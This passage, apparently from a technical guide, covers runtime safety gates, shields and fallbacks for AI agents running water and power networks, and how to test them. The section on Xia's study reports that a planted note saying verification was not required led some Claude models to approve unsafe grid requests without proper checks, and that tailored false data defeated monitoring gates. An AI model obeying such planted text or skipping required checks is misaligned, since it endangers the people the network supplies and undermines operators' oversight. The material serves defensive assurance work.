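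Engineers can work out the safe region for a single tank in advance. This may be impossible for a large network, so the monitor instead simulates what would happen if the fallback took over after the agent's next action, and allows the action only if the simulation ends safely. This method handles changes to the network better than a safe region worked out in advance, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

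*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses run-time checks so that engineers don't have to verify the fallback beforehand. The fallback proposes a plan, and the system adopts it only if it passes a check. If the fallback fails to find a new plan, the system follows the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks as the fallback to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. For a water company, a simple pump rule that an engineer can read is probably still a better fallback, because the people on duty also have to predict what the fallback will do.

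Real F-16s carry a related system that protects against human failure. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived. The system rolled it level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. This ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make them do so. Operators of a water or power network could likewise switch off a gate that often refuses harmless commands.

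### Shielding

A shield blocks unsafe actions before they reach the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats shield design as a game between the controller and the plant, in which the plant may make any move that a simplified model of it allows. Engineers compute the states from which the controller can always keep the plant safe. The shield then blocks every action that might lead out of those states and allows all others.

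One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and at most 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The tank must never run dry or reach 100 litres.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate could bring the tank to 100. A simple alarm at 99 litres would not guard against this, since the valve might have opened a second earlier and have to stay open. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank before the valve was free to open again.

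The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice after the agent has made it. Replacement also works with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield. But an agent that trains with a shield that replaces its unsafe choices may never learn to avoid them, so the company cannot remove the shield when training ends.

### Barrier functions

Many settings, such as pump speeds and export limits, vary continuously. For these, engineers often use a control barrier function, $h$, which measures how far the plant is from its limit. It is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. The controller must satisfy

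$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha(h)$ is zero when $h$ is zero and grows as $h$ grows. The plant may move towards the limit quickly when it is far away, but only slowly when it is close, and at the limit it may not move any closer.

For the water tower, let $h=\ell-2$, where $\ell$ is the level in metres, so that $h$ is the depth of water above the reserve. As in *Optimal Scheduling of Water Distribution Systems* (2018), the level changes at a rate equal to the net flow divided by the area of the tank. With pumping of $u$ m³ an hour, that rate is $(u-120)/100$. If the engineers choose $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, the condition becomes

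$$\frac{u-120}{100}\ge-0.5h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u\ge120-50h.$$

| Level (m) | Depth above the reserve, $h$ (m) | Fastest permitted fall (m/h) | Least pumping (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

A filter then sends the pump the permitted setting closest to the agent's choice. When the level is 3 m, the filter leaves a request for 100 m³ an hour unchanged but raises a request for zero to 70. Even if the agent always asks for zero, the depth above the reserve shrinks as $h_0e^{-0.5t}$, so the level never reaches the reserve. Starting from 4 m, it would be 2.27 m after four hours. A second function, $5-\ell$, prevents overflow in the same way.

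The filter works only if the pump is already running, because it adjusts the pump's speed from moment to moment. It makes these changes gradually, whereas Simplex switches abruptly between two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues note that the filter usually needs more computing.

### What the guarantees assume

Each method has a mathematical proof of safety, but the proof applies to a model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantees are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model.

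| Method | What must be true of the model | What must be true of the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback really can keep the plant safe from anywhere in the safe region. | The monitor receives the true state early enough to switch. |
| Shield | The simplified model includes everything the plant might do. | The readings place the plant in the right state of that model. |
| Barrier function | The equation for $dh/dt$ is right, and the equipment can always deliver the required action. | The state used to calculate $h$ is exact. |

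These assumptions fail in ordinary ways. If the hot-water valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres adds 9 litres and the tank overflows, even though the shield has followed its rules. If a burst main drains the water tower at 200 m³ an hour, a pump that can deliver only 150 m³ an hour cannot protect the reserve. The barrier condition must also hold at every moment. If $\alpha(h)=2h$ and the pump changes speed only once an hour, the fastest fall permitted at the start of the hour would bring the level down to the reserve in half an hour, and the pump could not respond for another half hour.

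Ordinary shields require knowledge of the plant, a condition that Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say is "seldom met in practice" in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A company could estimate the missing probabilities from its records, but a single best estimate can be dangerously wrong, especially when it rests on few tests. In the paper's experiments, shields built from single estimates could violate the safety requirement. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute a range for each probability and design the shield for the worst values in that range. They can then guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that the chance of a breach stays below a chosen threshold. This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary shield's, but it accounts for uncertainty in the estimates. More data narrows the ranges and lets the shield permit more actions.

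Faulty readings affect barrier functions just as directly. If the level sensor on the water tower reads 0.3 m too high, the filter lets the true level fall to 1.7 m, which takes 30 m³ from the firefighting reserve. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) builds a bound on such errors into the condition and reports a test on a Segway that estimated its position with a camera. The tank needs only a simple version of this. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 m, the filter should keep the reading above 2.3 m.

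In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) object that a measurement-robust function may not exist even where an ordinary one does. Their version adds a safety term that engineers can use without knowing the size of the error beforehand. Small errors then cause no breach, and larger ones cause a breach of limited size. But a company still needs a bound on the error to calculate how large that breach could be, and its safety case has to state that number.

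### Testing an action on the network twin

A gate for a power network has to predict how one command affects many lines at once, so it usually relies on a network twin, which is a simulated copy of the network. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for language-model agents. The agent can propose only certain types of command, such as changing a generator's output, opening a line or disconnecting some demand, and it has no password for the equipment. The gate checks that the command has a valid form, applies it to a copy of the current network state, and calculates the resulting power flows. It releases the command only if the network stays connected and every line, generator and disconnection stays within its limits. Otherwise, it blocks the command and sends an operator or a separately certified controller a list of the limits that the command would have broken.

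The guarantee holds only if every command passes through the gate, the equipment acts only on released commands, and the twin predicts the relevant results exactly. A company can largely secure the first two conditions by controlling access, but the twin's accuracy is harder to secure.

Rafy tested the gate on a small standard network with 14 connection points. A random program stood in for a language model under attack and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. Because that number depends on the program's settings, it isn't evidence of how easily an attacker could mislead a real model. Checking only the form of the commands stopped none of them, and a filter that searched for suspicious text let 210 through. The gate stopped all 421, taking less than a millisecond for each.

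This perfect score means little, because Rafy used the same network model to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the gate. It shows only that the software follows its own rule. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a separate test, in which the gate's model differed from the simulated network, as the main result:

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands approved: demand readings wrong by up to this much | Unsafe commands approved: real line ratings this far below the model's |
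|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

A line's rating is the most power it can safely carry. If the twin's figure is 100 MW and the true figure is 80 MW, the gate will approve an unsafe flow of 90 MW. The errors in demand did less harm because some figures were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out, while the incorrect ratings were all too high. Old records could easily cause this, for instance if nobody had lowered the ratings of ageing equipment.

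TwinGridShield does not calculate voltages, so it could not protect the feeder without a more detailed twin. It also checks one command at a time, so it would miss commands that are harmful only in combination.

A gate can also restrict what a language model does before it proposes anything. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant that may use only approved tools and a limited number of steps. An operator must approve any action with side effects, and the software copies the numbers in the assistant's answers directly from the tools' results, so the model cannot invent them. These rules hold whichever model the company installs, but they give no protection if the tools rely on an incorrect representation of the network.

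### When the agent and the gate share a mistake

Suppose a gate on the feeder approves any request that keeps the predicted voltage at or below 1.05 pu. The estimated voltage at the far house is 1.044 pu. The agent asks to raise the export limits, and the twin predicts a rise of 0.004 pu. The result would be 1.048 pu, so the gate approves the request.

A separate meter at the house reads 1.049 pu. If the meter is right, the true result would be 1.053 pu, which is above the limit. The agent and the gate agreed only because they used the same wrong estimate. A margin does not solve this, because the stricter gate in the earlier safety argument, which stops at 1.045 pu, would refuse this request but approve the same one if the estimate were 0.003 pu lower.

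This is a common-cause failure, and buying a second gate from another supplier would not prevent it if both gates received the same estimate. For the voltage claim to have independent support, the gate needs a reading that reaches it by another route, and it has to use that reading in the right way. It should add the predicted rise to the meter's reading:

$$1.049+0.004=1.053>1.05.$$

The gate then refuses. Combining the meter reading with all the other data may not correct the estimate enough, because the other data can outweigh the meter. In one simulation, adding the meter readings typically corrected only 16% of the error in the estimate. A 16% correction here would raise the estimate from 1.044 to 1.0448 pu, and the gate would still approve, at 1.0488 pu.

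The 16% comes from *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a November preprint that tests this problem in detail. Xia simulated a standard feeder with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations, and kept the "true" network separate from the operator's twin. The study used 1,654 requests to raise export limits, all of which would bring the highest voltage close to the limit of 1.05 pu. The safe requests would bring it to between 1.04 and 1.0495 pu, and the unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065 pu.

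The ordinary gate in this study combined the usual statistical tests for bad data with a twin that calculates voltages. When the data was genuine, the gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. Xia then fed false data from the solar installations into the operator's estimate. The test results hardly changed, and the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

The improved gate reads four customer meters that the attacker does not control, at points where the twin predicts the largest rise. It adds the predicted rise to each reading, as above. It then carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the measured change with the prediction before allowing the rest.

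| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, with false data | Safe requests refused, with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Reads the suspect source again and looks for contradictions | 94% | 3% |
| Reads independent meters and looks for contradictions | 58% | 4% |
| Improved gate | 3.1% | 22% |

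The table shows that a second reading from the same source helped very little, and that even independent meters helped much less when the gate only compared them with the estimate. The rates under false data are based on 147 unsafe requests, so the improved gate's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 7.3%.

Operators might be tempted to switch off a gate that refuses 22% of safe requests. The rate would be lower in daily use, because every safe request in the study lay within 1% of the limit. Refusals were concentrated among the requests closest to the limit, and Xia says the meter check almost never refuses one further away. A company could use the check only for requests near the limit. More meters would reduce unsafe approvals but increase refusals, because each extra meter is another chance for a small error to push a reading across the limit.

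Xia also tailored the false data to the improved gate, which then approved 87% of unsafe requests because its predicted rise still depended partly on the suspect data. Xia changed the gate to predict the rise from the limits the operator had set. In a new test with 143 unsafe requests, the changed gate approved 20% of them when given the tailored data. A gate that merged the same meter readings into its estimate approved 78%. Approving 20% is still far too many for a safety case that relies on the gate alone, and an attacker with more time or a different method might get more approved.

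Wrong records led the gates to approve unsafe requests even without an attacker. A street's supply has three phases, and a company's records may assign a house to the wrong one. In such cases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved gate 12%. The meters helped less here because, although they are independent of the solar data, the company looks up their phases in the same faulty records, so they can share a mistake with the twin.

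These results come from one researcher's simulation of one feeder at fixed moments in time, and nobody has shown that the percentages would be similar on a real line. The comparison between the gates is more reliable than the percentages, because every gate that used the meters received the same readings.

### Does an agent check for itself?

An agent can also read meters, so a compulsory gate might be unnecessary. Xia tested this with three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in 1,500 trials based on 150 cases. The models had tools to run the twin, read meters and try part of a request.

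The models did better than Xia had predicted. Without any gate, they read customer meters in 89% to 100% of trials, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data caused a breach. They were also cautious, allowing only 68% to 76% of the requested export in safe cases with accurate data, while a simple script with the improved gate allowed 96%.

But a planted note saying that verification was not required changed some of their decisions. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus was not affected. The improved gate blocked all three approvals. Across the whole trial, it prevented seven breaches and caused none.

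In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could use the improved gate's checker as a tool. In half of the trials they could ignore it, and in the other half the network accepted only actions the checker had approved.

| Agent | Breaches in 164 unsafe requests, checker voluntary | Breaches in 164 unsafe requests, checker compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Script that never uses the checker | 72 | 0 |

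For the two models, the differences between voluntary and compulsory use of the checker are small enough to be chance. Haiku used the checker in 93% of the voluntary trials and Sonnet used it in all of them, so requiring it could change little. Nearly all the breaches came from actions that the checker had wrongly approved, mostly because of wrong phase records, and making a checker compulsory cannot correct its mistakes.

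The compulsory check is still useful, because a company cannot be sure that the next version of a model, or a model that has read a more persuasive note, will check as often as these two did. The script shows what the compulsory check protects against, although it also got no exports approved when the check was compulsory. The compulsory check reduced the export that the models allowed in safe cases by 2 to 5 percentage points, which seems an acceptable loss. The trials covered only one family of models, with tools that Xia designed, and the attackers did not adapt to the models' habits.

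### When stopping is unsafe

All these designs need a safe fallback after a refusal. A car can usually stop, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aeroplane cannot, so its fallback might be to fly in circles. A spacecraft's might be to enter a safe orbit. Most infrastructure is more like the aeroplane, because stopping the service harms people.

Sending no command can be as dangerous as sending an unsafe one. TwinGridShield blocks an unsafe command and sends nothing in its place, which is safe only if the network is already safe and will stay that way. Suppose the feeder's export limits are 40, 20 and 15 kW, the substation is at 1.02 pu, and the far house is at 1.045 pu. If the gate refuses the agent's next set of limits and the old ones stay in force, a rise in the substation voltage to 1.03 pu takes the far house to 1.055 pu. The old limits are now unsafe, even if the refused ones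 were too. The stored cap of 8 kW for each owner would keep the house just below 1.04 pu.

What a fallback has to supply depends on the service:

| Service | What happens if the equipment simply stops | What the fallback must keep supplying |
|---|---|---|
| Water tower | The tank drains, and firefighters and customers lose their water. | Enough pumping to meet demand and keep the reserve |
| Chlorine dosing | Untreated water enters the mains. | A dose that is safe for both clean and contaminated water |
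| Electricity feeder | Homes lose power, including those with medical equipment. | Voltage within limits, with some solar export where possible |
| Railway tunnel | A train may stand in smoke or floodwater. | Enough power and signalling to bring trains to a safe place |

Chlorine dosing shows that a fallback can be very simple. Contamination in the earlier example uses up 2 mg/L of chlorine, and water leaving the works must contain between 0.8 and 4 mg/L. A fixed dose of 3.4 mg/L leaves 3.4 mg/L in clean water and 1.4 mg/L in contaminated water, both within the limits. The pump can deliver this dose without a reading of the chlorine level. Worse contamination would need more chlorine, and people might complain about the taste, but the fallback would protect them while engineers repaired the sensor or the agent.

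A fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. If the water tower switches to its fallback because the level sensor is faulty, a pump rule that uses the same sensor is no help. A separate float switch would be better. The feeder's stored cap meets this requirement because it still works when communications fail.

Even a simple rule involves choices about whom to supply. *Optimal Pump Control for Water Distribution Networks via Data-based Distributional Robustness* (2020) compares its method with an hourly rule that switches pumps on or off to keep the levels in three tanks between 525 and 530 feet. One pump responds to two of the tanks, and sometimes one tank needs it on while the other needs it off. The researchers gave one tank priority, a choice that in a real town would decide which district risks low pressure.

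Finally, the fallback has to last until the agent or a person can safely take over, and the handover to people needs its own arrangements. If the pump itself fails, the water tower's 200 m³ reserve lasts less than two hours at normal demand. The feeder's cap can stay in place for days, but the owners lose income the whole time. If a fleet of feeders switches to the cap at once, the inverters should reduce their output gradually where the voltage allows, so that the grid does not suddenly lose tens of megawatts. The company also has to run its fallbacks regularly, because a standby pump that nobody has started for two years may not start when the agent fails.

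## Testing before the agent is given control

Gates, fallbacks and margins are unproven until a company has tried them with the agent they are meant to restrain. It makes sense to start testing where a failure has no consequences and finish with the agent controlling real equipment. Each step is more realistic than the one before, and usually slower. A simulator can run a year of operation overnight, while a trial on a real line needs a year to cover one summer.

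### Learning to run a power network

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, so they cannot practise on the physical network, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out. The French transmission operator RTE therefore built Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator, and in 2019 launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network.

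The agent operates a simulated transmission grid in five-minute steps. At each step, it sees the flow on every line and how much power each site produces and consumes. It can leave the grid unchanged, switch a line, or rearrange the connections inside a substation so that power takes another route. These actions cost almost nothing. In later competitions, it could also change how much power the generators produce, which is expensive. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, and its power moves to other lines and may overload those too. The run ends as soon as any customer loses power.

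*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, which attracted more than 300 participants and had two tracks. In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the share of renewable energy varied, and the agents did not know the mix in advance. The organisers ran each agent through 24 hidden weeks, two from each month of the year, and averaged the scores. An agent scored -100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week. The remaining 20 points were for reducing operating costs further, and no participant earned any of them.

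A team from Baidu won both tracks, with 59.3 and 51.1 points. It cut more than 70,000 possible switching actions to 1,000 and trained a neural network to pick promising ones. The agent then tried these in the simulator and chose the one that left the lines least loaded. The ten best teams on each track all used the simulator this way at run time.

In the robustness track, there were nine weeks out of 24 that no agent completed, almost all of them in winter, when demand is high. In the adaptability track, the seven unfinished weeks all had a renewable share of 27% or 32%, and 32% was slightly outside the range used in training. An operator who saw only an average score of 59 out of 100 would not know that the failures were concentrated in winter.

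Marot and colleagues call some of the winner's moves "seemingly super-human", but the scoring scale compared agents with doing nothing, not with human operators. Learning was also not always necessary. The team in second place on the adaptability track scored 49.3 with a program that simulated 200 listed actions. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that neither the second nor the third team in 2022 used a learned agent. The second team had tried learned agents, but they could not beat its own brute-force search. A company testing a learned controller should run a simple program through the same scenarios. If the simple program does as well, the safety case becomes much easier to write.

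The 2021 edition tested whether an agent could recognise that it was about to fail. An agent earned points for raising an alarm in good time before a collapse, and more if it named the right part of the grid. The number of alarms was limited, so an agent could not raise one all the time.

Results on larger grids are much worse than the competition scores might suggest. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a simulated month standard learning algorithms could keep a grid running. On a grid with 14 substations, the best algorithm managed 99% of the month when a rule made it do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity, and 74% without that rule. On the grids with 36 and 118 substations, no method in the main comparison exceeded 29%, or about nine days. A 48-hour limit on training probably made these results worse.

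Marchesini and colleagues also trained an agent with explicit limits on overloads, using the constrained form of the decision problem. It ran the small grid poorly and overloaded lines more severely than the agents trained without them. Including a limit in the training objective is therefore not evidence that the trained agent will stay within it.

These simulations are also easier than real grids. Their data is realistic but synthetic. Real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points, but *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) still reports experiments on the 14-substation grid from the first competition. Operators must normally be able to lose any single component safely, whereas the simulator disconnects only some lines at random. A more basic problem for the feeder is that Grid2Op manages the voltage itself and leaves only the loading of the lines to the agent, so even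 a perfect score would not support a claim about voltage.

A company would therefore need its own simulator for the feeder. Like Xia, it should keep the simulated "true" network separate from the operator's model and deliberately build some errors into the model. The company should also keep some scenarios hidden until the end. One team in the 2020 competition scored about 10 points lower on the final scenarios than on the practice ones because it had fitted its agent too closely to the practice set.

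### Benchmarks for language-model agents

A language-model agent that calls engineering tools needs a different kind of test, because it can get the right answer without checking it, or do the right checks and fail to report them. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes these cases. The agent receives a grid model and a set of tools, and can run a limited number of exact calculations. A log records every tool call, and a hidden evaluator recalculates everything the agent claimed.

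In the first test, the agent had to report the 20 pairs of simultaneous outages that would cause the worst overloads on a standard grid with 39 connection points. It could check 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and it received credit only for the worst pairs it had both checked and reported. Mylonas and colleagues ran each agent on eight versions of the grid.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs checked and reported |
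|---|---|
| Script that checks the lines with the highest loads first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The agents had a tool that gave them the same ranking the best script followed. GPT-5.5 could have scored 52% by checking the first 80 pairs on that list and reporting the worst. GPT-5.5's results varied widely from one version of the grid to another. Command-R checked 13% of the worst pairs but usually did not submit a report. None of the four models tried to reduce the overloads by changing the generators' output, although they had a tool for it. A scripted method that did so reduced the average severity of the 20 worst cases by about 8%.

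Mylonas and colleagues also define a "false-safe" rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from the agent's checked report. This is close to the measure a safety case needs, because an operator can usually tolerate a false alarm better than a false assurance. But in the first test, 52 pairs count as dangerous and the report can include only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%. A company using the measure would have to let the agent report every danger it finds.

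The test used simplified equations that leave out voltage and covered only eight versions of one grid, a small sample. Mylonas and colleagues say that it is not a ranking of models. Its most useful result is probably how the models failed, and a second benchmark found something similar. In *PowerBench* (2026), several leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled to combine information from several devices. Many failures came after the model had retrieved the evidence it needed. A test that only checked whether an agent had read the right meter would miss these failures.

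The US government has also built test facilities. The US Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced Mjölnir, a testbed where utilities and suppliers can upload a model and attack it to see whether it behaves unsafely or leaks data. Three months later, the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, an extension for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology.

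Stormbreaker offers two kinds of experiment. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one part of the setup, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder until the agent fails. For the feeder, engineers could keep the model fixed and change only the text of a maintenance note, or raise the substation voltage step by step to find where the agent's limits become unsafe. Neither announcement includes test results, so they are evidence that the method exists but not that any agent has passed.

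### Proving bounds on a neural network

A simulation tests an agent on particular combinations of input values, so it may miss the worst case. For a small learned controller, formal verification can cover every combination within chosen limits. Engineers specify a range for each input and calculate the range of possible outputs.

Suppose a tiny network sets the far owner's export limit. Its input, $x$, runs from 0 when the substation is at 1.00 pu to 1 when it is at 1.027 pu. The limit in kilowatts is

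$$y=20-10h_1+10h_2,\qquad h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-0.5).$$

The simplest method passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Here, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5, so $y$ must lie between 10 and 25 kW. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the owner always gets the guaranteed 15 kW. The method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, but $h_1$ can be 1 only if $h_2$ is 0.5.

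Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. Each unit is either on or off, with an output of zero when off, and once these states are fixed the network is a linear formula. When $x$ is below 0.5, $h_2$ is off and $y=20-10x$, which falls from 20 to 15. When $x$ is above 0.5, both units are on and $y$ is always 15. The minimum over every voltage in the range, including those nobody tested, is therefore exactly 15 kW.

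For larger networks, a solver can do the splitting. If the input $z$ to a unit lies between $L$ and $U$, with $L<0<U$, engineers can write $h=\max(0,z)$ as

$$h\ge0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le Ub,\quad h\le z-L(1-b),\quad b\in\{0,1\},$$

where $b$ records whether the unit is on. The solver then searches for the combination of inputs and on-off states that gives the worst output. With 50 such units there are up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. A good solver can rule out most of them without trying them, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

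*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to neural networks that predicted the cheapest way to run the generators on grids with up to 300 connection points. The proven worst-case errors were up to ten times as large as the worst errors found by ordinary testing. They occurred at the edges of the range of inputs used in training, and training on a wider range than the one in actual use reduced them. For the feeder, this would mean training the controller for substation voltages somewhat above 1.027 pu, even though it will never have authority at those voltages.

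The proof doesn't establish that the inputs are correct, and it covers the physical network only if engineers also include equations for the cables. Venzke and colleagues used simplified equations without voltages. A complete proof for a large language model is far from feasible, since such models have billions of parameters and nobody can specify the range of texts they might receive. Al-Refai and colleagues list limited integration of formal verification as a gap in every field they surveyed. For a language-model agent, verifying the gate is more practical.

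### Real inverters and live data

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real control equipment to a simulated network. For the feeder, a computer calculates the voltage at each house, an amplifier reproduces it at the terminals of a real inverter, and the inverter's response goes back into the calculation. This finds faults that are excluded by the assumptions of a pure simulation. For example, an inverter rated at 50 kW might treat a limit of "15", meant as kilowatts, as a percentage and allow only 7.5 kW.

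This testing also reveals timing faults. Suppose the limits are 40, 20 and 15 kW and the substation is at 1.02 pu, which puts the far house at 1.045 pu. The near owner then needs only 15 kW, so the agent gives the spare capacity to the other two by raising their limits to 27.5 and 18.3 kW. The gate approves the change because the far house would still be at 1.045 pu. But if the near owner's inverter responds a minute later than the others, the near house is still exporting 40 kW when the other two increase their exports. The far house then reaches 1.05 pu for that minute, which leaves no margin for errors in the network twin.

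A laboratory can test each model of inverter installed on the street, but it cannot reveal a loose connection in somebody's garage or reproduce years of ordinary use. The next step is shadow mode, in which the agent receives live data from the real line and the company records its decisions without carrying them out. This shows how the agent handles missing readings, late forecasts and unusual customer behavior, how often the gate would reject the agent's limits, and how often the substation voltage is above 1.027 pu, where the company's main claim does not apply.

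Shadow mode cannot show what the agent's decisions would have caused. If the old fixed cap of 8 kW per house stays in force, exports raise the voltage at the far house by only 0.0096 pu. A 10% error in the cable data would then appear as a discrepancy of about 0.001 pu, which is easy to mistake for meter noise. Under the agent's limits, the same error would be 0.0025 pu, half the gate's safety margin. The line also does not respond to the agent's decisions, which gives the agent misleading feedback. A language-model agent might react by repeating a command or looking for another way to send it. Shadow mode also produces no real refusals, but engineers can return simulated ones to see what the agent does.

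### How long without a failure?

Suppose that failures occur independently and at a constant average rate $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is

$$\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

A trial without failures proves little unless it is very long. To claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails at most once in 100,000 hours ($10^{-5}$ per hour), the company needs 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years at a single site. If one failure occurs during the trial, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

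With a hundred sites, 300,000 hours take 125 days, or about four months. But this calculation assumes that an hour at one site is equivalent to an hour at any other. Four months from October to January would include hardly any hours of strong solar export, so they would provide almost no evidence about high voltage in June. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If the agent fails only in a rare weather pattern that covers the whole region, testing it on a hundred neighbouring feeders covers only four months of weather, even though the operating hours add up to 34 years.

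Updates make the problem worse. If the supplier changes the model every three months and the company counts only hours with the current version, a failure-free record at one site can never rule out a rate of 12 failures a year.

Simulation produces test hours much faster, but the totals can still be smaller than they seem. *Learning to Run Power Networks* set aside about 100 scenarios of 28 days each for its final tests, or roughly 67,000 hours. An agent that survived all of them would have shown a failure rate below about $4.5\times10^{-5}$ per hour, and only for the kinds of failure that the simulator can produce.

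A more practical approach is to divide the claim between the agent and the gate. If the agent proposes unsafe limits at most once in 3,000 hours and the gate misses at most 3% of unsafe proposals, then at most one unsafe proposal gets through in 100,000 hours. Supporting the agent's rate takes about 9,000 hours in shadow mode without an unsafe proposal, which is just over a year at one site. Supporting the gate's rate takes 100 unsafe test proposals without a miss. However, the two rates can be multiplied only if the gate is no more likely to fail when the agent is wrong. If false data misleads both, and the gate then misses 95% of unsafe proposals, as the ordinary gate did in Xia's simulation, there could be nearly three breaches a year.

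### Testing who bears the burden

A fairness test compares the agent's decisions with the rule the regulator chose. The owners' shares need not be equal, since the proportional rule gives the near owner more power than the far one. For the feeder, engineers can run the agent through several thousand situations and use a separate program to calculate each owner's correct share. They then count each owner's shortfalls, which are situations where the owner gets less than 15 kW or falls more than 5% below the correct share. By the same statistics as before, engineers need about 300 representative situations without a shortfall for each owner to support a claim that the owner's shortfalls occur at most 1% of the time. Pooling results from the three owners to reach 300 would hide a problem that affects only one of them.

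The test should measure lost energy as well as limits. Suppose the far owner's limit is 30% too low on the sunniest fifth of days and 7.5% too high on the rest, so the average error is zero. The owner still loses energy on sunny days, when the panels reach the limit, and gains nothing from the higher limit on cloudy days, when they don't.

Engineers can find some unfairness more easily by changing a single fact that should not matter. They can swap the order of the owners in the data file, or give one of them a long record of complaints, and rerun the same afternoon. If any limit changes, the agent or its solver is using something the rule does not mention.

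For power cuts, the company should record who loses supply, for how long and how often. If the rule is that four districts share shut-offs equally, each should have about 10 out of 40. A district with 18 would be a strong warning, because if shut-offs were assigned fairly at random, a given district would get 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time, and at least one of the four would do so at most 2% of the time. Random scenarios are a poor way to test protection for a small group, such as six households with medical equipment, so engineers should search for the situation that is worst for each household. They must keep these cases out of the yearly totals, because including them would make the totals unrealistic.

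Sometimes the agent follows the rule exactly and the results are still unacceptable, perhaps because one street loses most of its summer income. The company should then take the results back to the regulator instead of quietly adjusting the agent.

### Widening authority in steps

After shadow mode, the agent can start to control the line, with an engineer approving each set of limits. At first, the gate might allow a predicted voltage of at most 1.035 pu at the far house. Guaranteeing each owner 15 kW raises that voltage by 0.018 pu, so the agent could control the line only while the substation voltage is at or below 1.017 pu. Above that, the fixed cap would stay in force.

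This first step provides evidence that shadow mode could not. If the substation is at 1.015 pu and the twin predicts a rise of 0.020 pu, a 10% error in the cable data makes the real rise 0.022 pu. Engineers can see the difference on a meter while the house is still well below 1.05 pu, and correct the data before raising the ceiling to 1.04 and then 1.045 pu.

The company should loosen only one limit on the agent at a time. If it raises the voltage ceiling in the same week that it stops requiring approval, nobody will know which change caused a new problem. It could first widen the range of conditions in which the agent works while engineers still approve each action, then let the agent act unless an engineer objects, and finally let it act alone. After testing the agent on one feeder, the company could add ten with different cable lengths and numbers of solar panels, and later a hundred.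 Expanding in stages also limits how many feeders a shared fault can affect.

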